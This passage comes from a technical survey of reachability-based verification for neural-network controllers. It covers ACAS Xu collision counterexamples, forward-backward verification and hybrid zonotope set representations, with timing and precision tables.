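If the ownship flew straight, the intruder would cross behind it and pass on its right, coming no closer than about 4,300 ft. The controller gives "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds. Then, with the intruder still 54,540 ft away, it commands a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right, mostly weakly and sometimes strongly, for the rest of the encounter. After 54 seconds of turning, the ownship's heading has changed by almost 90 degrees and the intruder is 254 ft away.

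The controller thus causes a collision in an encounter that would otherwise have been harmless. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems can miss this kind of failure, because it compares the total number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can score well while still causing some collisions.

Three other collisions in the study happen for different reasons. In one, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, but is too slow to get away. A longer range might solve this, but would probably require retraining the networks. In the collision at 964 ft/s, the ownship turns right throughout the last minute, and the final distance is 498.5 ft, just inside the limit.

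The fourth counterexample has the slowest intruder, at 390 ft/s. The controller turns the ownship left for well over a minute. When the intruder is 4,852 ft away, it passes directly behind the ownship, and the input angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. At that moment the command changes from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft end up 471 ft apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause.

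The model already assumes perfect sensors, so better sensors would not prevent any of these collisions.

### How rarely random simulation finds them

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number the system's developers had used. They ran a hundred batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and a hundred with shrinking vertical separation. The starting states covered the full range of directions and speeds.

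| | Same altitude | Shrinking vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| fastest ownship in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

When the aircraft fly at the same altitude, a batch of this size is enough to reveal that the system is unsafe. When their vertical separation is shrinking, more than nine batches in ten would find no collisions, because the aircraft must also come close horizontally just as they reach the same altitude. Random runs also miss the less obvious combinations of speeds. In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the slowest intruder flew at 928 ft/s, while the backward search found collisions with intruders as slow as 390 ft/s.

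Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, tested how much the collision rate depends on the intruder flying straight. With all directions and speeds chosen at random, 0.0008% of their runs at the same altitude ended in a collision. When the intruder instead turned at a constant rate, the figure was between 0.04% and 0.06%, at least 50 times as high. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight therefore leaves out many of the dangerous cases.

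### Why the earlier proofs still stand

None of the four collisions falls within the starting states, speeds and networks covered by an earlier proof. The intruder is faster than the ownship in all four, and almost ten times as fast in one, whereas Clavière and colleagues analysed an ownship faster than the intruder. The tail chase from behind that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved safe resembles the collision described above, but its ownship flies at 463 ft/s, compared with 114 ft/s in the collision.

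Julian and Kochenderfer's proof concerns different networks and a slightly faster ownship. They warn that their method cannot guarantee safety if the intruder is at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because the intruder can then chase the ownship into a collision. Bak and Tran's intruders, however, do not chase the ownship.

So many proofs could succeed partly because the collisions are rare. At the same altitude, only about one in 90,000 random encounters ended in a collision, so a small starting set will usually contain no state that leads to one.

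Conversely, Bak and Tran's proof for an ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s does not show that the original networks are safe at those speeds. For certification, Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding in the controller used in flight, which would close this gap. They expect this to reduce performance only slightly.

Christensen and colleagues have built collision-avoidance controllers that round each state to the nearest grid point in flight. Each controller combines neural networks with a small table of the grid points where the networks are wrong, so at every grid point it gives exactly the same command as the original lookup table. A closed-loop analysis would still have to show that these commands prevent collisions. Bak and Tran's search would need some changes for the horizontal version, because its grid uses distance and angles and so has cells with curved edges.

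Sheikhi and Bak note that rounding, like other methods that use a grid, becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In 2023, they considered the available tools unable to produce a full proof for the original, unrounded ACAS Xu networks.

### Meeting in the middle

A program can also divide the work between both directions. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, split a period of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the unsafe set, with F + B = T. The system is safe over the period if

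- none of the forward sets touches the unsafe set, and
- the last forward set does not touch any of the backward sets.

A run that becomes unsafe during the first F steps violates the first condition, and one that becomes unsafe later must be in one of the backward sets at step F, which violates the second.

Proving that a vehicle reaches a goal requires a different kind of backward set. It must contain only states from which the vehicle is certain to reach the goal, so the program has to err toward making the set too small rather than too large. The last forward set must lie entirely inside it.

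The controllers in these tests output continuous values and the motion is non-linear, so the program has no single matrix to invert. For each state variable, it calculates the smallest and largest values from which the system could enter the target set. These bounds form a box, and the program repeats the calculation inside the box to shrink it. For a model of an aircraft's orientation, repeating the calculation made the box about 200 times smaller.

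If a vehicle can reach the unsafe region from two separate areas, even a tight box around both covers the gap between them, so an overlap between the box and the forward set means only that a violation is possible.

A backward step takes more computation than a forward step, so Akinwande and colleagues used at least three forward steps for each backward one. For the car, they used 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. They tested three network sizes on each of three tasks, and the table gives the range of times in seconds.

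| Task | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| cart | 2.0 to 3.3 | 6.4 to 8.9 | 10.1 to 16.7 |
| car | 1,158 to 2,928 | 260 to 409 | 261 to 385 |
| aircraft orientation | 5,823 to 7,223 | 3,459 to 4,182 | 7,350 to 10,659 |

One forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. For the car, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as the forward run on a single property and 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on both. For the aircraft's orientation, it was about 1.7 times as fast at proving that the system avoids unsafe states, but took about twice as long to check both properties. On the cart, FABRIC's extra work outweighed any benefit. The team did not test FABRIC on ACAS Xu.

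A better forward method later brought a larger gain. CLIPPER, the program Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, took 79 seconds on the competition's version of the car task. The forward method in the FABRIC comparison took 3,941 seconds on the same problem, about 50 times as long. CLIPPER computes many bounds at once on graphics processors. Its developers have not compared it directly with FABRIC.

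## Storing the union of sets without filling the gaps

Boxes, zonotopes and star sets are all convex, so a program that uses them has to either store two distant sets separately or fill the gap between them. Hybrid zonotopes avoid this choice because a single one can describe several separate sets.

### One object for many convex pieces

A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with linear constraints in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, define it as a set of the form

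{ c + Gξ + Hβ : ξ ∈ [−1, 1]ᵐ, β ∈ {−1, 1}ⁿ, Aξ + Bβ = d }.

Here c is the centre, and the columns of G and H are fixed vectors. Each choice of the n binary coefficients β gives a convex polyhedron, which may be empty, so the whole set is a union of up to 2ⁿ convex polyhedra.

The earlier obstacle example had two intervals, [−600, −400] and [400, 600]. As a hybrid zonotope, they are

x = 500β + 100ξ.

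The formula gives the left interval when β = −1 and the right interval when β = 1. It never gives a position between −400 and 400, so the false "turn" command from that example does not arise. If β could take any value from −1 to 1, the formula would give the convex hull, [−600, 600].

The constraints allow pieces of different sizes. Suppose a program adds a second continuous coefficient η and the constraint ξ + 0.5β − η = −0.5. When β = −1, the constraint becomes ξ = η, which leaves ξ free. When β = 1, it becomes ξ = η − 1, so ξ cannot be positive and the right interval shrinks to [400, 500].

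### From one neuron to a closed-loop step

Ortiz and colleagues store a whole network in this form. They describe a function by its graph, the set of all its input-output pairs. For inputs between −a and a, the graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (a, a). These are neighbouring sides of the parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). They place a copy of the parallelogram against each of these two sides. One binary coefficient selects a copy, and the intersection of that copy with the original is exactly one of the two segments.

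Linear constraints that express the weighted sums then connect the layers. A network with N ReLU nodes needs 4N continuous coefficients, N binary ones and 3N constraints. The resulting set F contains exactly the pairs (x, u) in which u is the network's output for x.

If the plant moves according to x′ = Ax + Bu, the next reachable set is

Rₖ₊₁ = { Ax + Bu : (x, u) ∈ F, x ∈ Rₖ }.

A program computes it by intersecting F with the current reachable set and applying one linear map. Both operations are exact, and the program builds F only once.

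Storing the state x and the controller output u jointly can give a tighter result than storing their ranges separately. Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, the controller outputs u = max(0, x), and the plant moves to x′ = x − 2u. The exact range of x′ is [−2, 0]. A program that stored only the ranges of x and u would get [−6, 2], because it would include combinations that never occur, such as x = −2 with u = 2.

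### Checking for a collision

The verifier still has to check whether any choice of coefficients gives an unsafe state. This requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns can take only discrete values. Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), solve one such program per time step. They let the continuous coefficients exceed their usual limit of 1 and compute the smallest limit at which the reachable set and the unsafe region share a state. The two sets are disjoint if and only if that limit is greater than 1.

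The false collision from earlier shows how this works. After five steps, the intruder is between 900 and 1,500 ft to the left or right of the ownship and 0 to 400 ft ahead. One hybrid zonotope describes both sets:

x = 1200β + 300ξ₁,  y = 200 + 200ξ₂.

The unsafe region is a square with 1,000 ft sides centered on the ownship, written as x = 500η₁ and y = 500η₂, and every coefficient must lie between −1 and 1. If β = 1, the reachable set and the unsafe region share a state only if 1200 + 300ξ₁ = 500η₁. This requires at least one coefficient to have a magnitude of 1.5 or more, with the minimum reached at ξ₁ = −1.5 and η₁ = 1.5. By symmetry, the same holds for β = −1. Both cases exceed the limit of 1, so the encounter is safe.

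Solvers usually start by relaxing the problem, letting each binary coefficient take any value from −1 to 1. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, they fix one coefficient at −1 and then at 1, and examine each case. In this example, the relaxed problem allows β = 0 and therefore x = 0, which is the false collision. Fixing β removes it. The solver works much like a program that merges sets and undoes a merge only when it causes a violation.

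In the worst case, the solver has to examine all 2ⁿ combinations of values for the n binary coefficients. Hybrid zonotopes avoid propagating up to P^q sets separately, but the safety check can still take exponential time. The number of binary coefficients grows with time, because every closed-loop step adds one for each ReLU node.

However, most combinations may be impossible. Ortiz and colleagues tested a network with 12 ReLU nodes that steers a simple system with a position and a velocity towards a target. Five steps produced 60 binary coefficients, but only eight of the 2⁶⁰ combinations satisfied the constraints. In a 40-node network that approximates a mathematical function, 829 of the 2⁴⁰ combinations did. This helps the solver only if it can rule out large groups of impossible combinations early.

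### Times and precision on small systems

Zhang and Xu compared their method with convex ones on a similar system over two steps. The starting set is two squares with sides of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1 between them. The excess in the table is how much larger the computed set is than the exact one after the second step.

| Method | Time (s) | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| one hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| separate constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
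| linear programming | 0.032 | 334% |
| linear programming, starting set split | 2.297 | 23% |
| semidefinite programming | 108.77 | 79% |
| semidefinite programming, starting set split | 5,222.91 | 33% |

Semidefinite programming is a more powerful but slower kind of convex optimisation. Both exact methods were faster than every convex method except the simplest. Storing the pieces in one object took about half as long as following them separately, and the safety check took 0.016 seconds compared with 0.063.

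These results provide little evidence about long encounters, because binary coefficients have little time to accumulate in two steps. The coefficients can also accumulate much faster in this early method than in the encoding by Ortiz and colleagues. Zhang and Xu split the set at each ReLU node and rejoin the halves, each of which carries its own copy of all earlier binary coefficients. If every node requires a split, each node turns n coefficients into 2n + 1, so twelve nodes can produce 4,095 binary coefficients instead of 12.

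### Merging inside the object

To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu let some binary coefficients take any value from −1 to 1. This merges pieces and is always sound. They also combine parallel vectors and use constraints to eliminate continuous coefficients, choosing those whose removal enlarges the set least.

On a four-variable model of lateral (sideways) motion, the reduced set was 8% too large over a single step, compared with 20% for an older convex approximation. The reduced set took 0.079 seconds and the exact set took 0.062, so any time savings would have to come from later steps or from the safety check.

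Zhang and Xu state that relaxing all the binary coefficients gives exactly the convex hull of the reachable set. Their proof works for the union of two convex pieces, but the claim does not hold in general. Suppose a network has one input t between −1 and 1 and two hidden nodes that both compute max(0, t). The real output pairs of these nodes form the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The method applies the ReLU operations one after the other. After the first, the pairs include (0, −1) and (1, 1), and relaxing the binary coefficient also allows their midpoint, (0.5, 0). The second operation leaves that point unchanged, so the relaxed result contains a point outside the convex hull of the real pairs.

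Later methods choose which nodes get a binary coefficient. A node needs one only if its input can be either negative or positive. Replacing the two line segments of its graph with their convex hull removes the binary coefficient. If the input ranges from α to β, with α < 0 < β, this hull is a triangle with area −αβ/2. The area is 0.1 for inputs from −0.1 to 2, and 2 for inputs from −2 to 2.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) uses the triangle if the range is lopsided enough, and also combines nodes whose values lie in similar ranges. The user sets a tolerance for each simplification, and the result is exact if both tolerances are zero.

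In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead set a fixed limit on the number of binary coefficients. They rank the nodes of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles and keep binary coefficients for those with the largest areas. The cap Γ in the 2020 ACAS Xu analysis is similar but limits the number of sets. A limit of ten binary coefficients still allows up to 1,024 pieces.

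The test used two carts connected by springs and dampers, with small recurrent networks (networks that carry information from one step to the next) modeling the motion and acting as the controller. The exact set needed three binary coefficients at the second time step and nine at the fifth. Limiting the number of binary coefficients to two made the sets visibly larger. The example is tiny, since nine binary coefficients give only 512 combinations to check.

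### A list of fragments

A program can also keep the pieces in an ordinary list. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems*, do this for systems whose state space is divided into regions, each with its own affine dynamics. They study problems in which many objects receive the same input, such as a swarm of tiny magnetic robots in a shared magnetic field. Their verifier checks whether a given sequence of inputs brings every possible starting state to a target.

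When a set crosses a border between regions, the verifier cuts it along the border and moves each fragment according to the motion in its own region. In a test system with eight regions that meet at one point, any starting box with this point in its interior splits into eight fragments in the first step. The number can grow at every later crossing, so the program merges fragments whenever there are more than 300. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the program merged fragments or the total number of fragments.

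They also divide the starting positions into cells and halve the sides of any cell for which no input sequence passes the check. Smaller starting sets cross fewer borders. In the end, they found a working sequence for every cell:

| System | Cells | Verifier runs | Median time of a successful run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight regions | 1,296 | 6,335 | 3.2 |
| robot swarm | 120 | 260 | 9.0 |
| parts on a tilting tray | 720 | 3,506 | 53.6 |

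A list makes each check simpler. The verifier tests every fragment separately with convex optimisation, whereas a hybrid zonotope would require a mixed-integer program.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much precision the exact cuts add by replacing each fragment with its bounding box after every cut and repeating the analysis with the same inputs. Boxes were nearly always enough for a proof, but the computed sets often reached the target later. This happened for 971 cells, and the proof failed for another 10.

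Merging is also less risky in this problem than in collision avoidance. The target (an ellipsoid) and the allowed region (a box) are both convex. If all the fragments lie inside a convex region, so does their convex hull, so merging them causes no immediate false alarm. In collision avoidance, the safe positions surround the collision circle and do not form a convex set. Even with a convex target, the false states added by merging can still cause problems later if they lie in a region where the system moves differently.

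### Curved sets

Hybrid zonotopes have flat sides, so they cannot exactly represent the curved sets that non-linear motion produces. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the coefficients. These can also represent gaps, for example with the constraint β² = 1, which forces β to be −1 or 1, so x = 500β + 100ξ again describes two separate intervals. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) adds binary coefficients to this representation directly.

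The team used constrained polynomial zonotopes for systems whose equations of motion must be estimated from measurements. The program multiplies the set of models that fit the data by the set of possible states. Existing methods enclose the product in a simpler shape, while the new one represents it exactly. Computing the first time step took 0.022 seconds instead of 0.006 on a linear system, and 2.0 seconds instead of 0.0045 on a polynomial one, about 450 times as long.

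The new sets were clearly tighter in the plots, but the team doesn't report how much smaller they are. The times also leave out later steps, when the set descriptions grow and may have to be simplified. These times cannot be compared with the hybrid-zonotope results, because the tests involve no neural controller and the program also has to allow for many possible models.

### Controllers that pick the best-scoring command

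Most of these methods were not designed for a controller like ACAS Xu. The hybrid-zonotope studies by Ortiz and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu use the network's output directly as a continuous control input. Huang and colleagues check a fixed sequence of inputs. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, however, applies hybrid zonotopes to VCAS, which picks from a list of advisories.

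Hybrid zonotopes can represent the choice of the lowest-scoring command because "strong left has the lowest score" means that four linear inequalities hold between the five scores. A program can intersect the graph of the network with these inequalities, apply the motion for a strong left turn, and do the same for the other four commands. The union of the five results is again a hybrid zonotope. The program also has to store the command with each state.

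For ACAS Xu, the object would be very large. The five networks used at equal altitude have 300 ReLU nodes each, so one step could add 1,500 binary coefficients, and 20 steps could add 30,000. Tight bounds on the nodes' inputs would remove some of these coefficients. The result would also be an over-approximation, because the conversion from positions to distance and angles is non-linear and has to be enclosed. A non-linear plant causes the same problem, and *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) computes only over-approximations in that case.

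A list of fragments suits controllers that round their inputs. If the controller gives one fixed command in each cell and the motion under each command is affine, the closed loop is a piecewise affine system with the cells as its regions. The program then needs no binary coefficients for the network, because it can look up the command for each fragment. Bak and Tran's backward search already cuts sets along cell borders. A forward version could follow the fragments from the start of an encounter, but it would have to either limit their number, as the verifier by Huang and colleagues does, or follow every fragment that the cell borders create.
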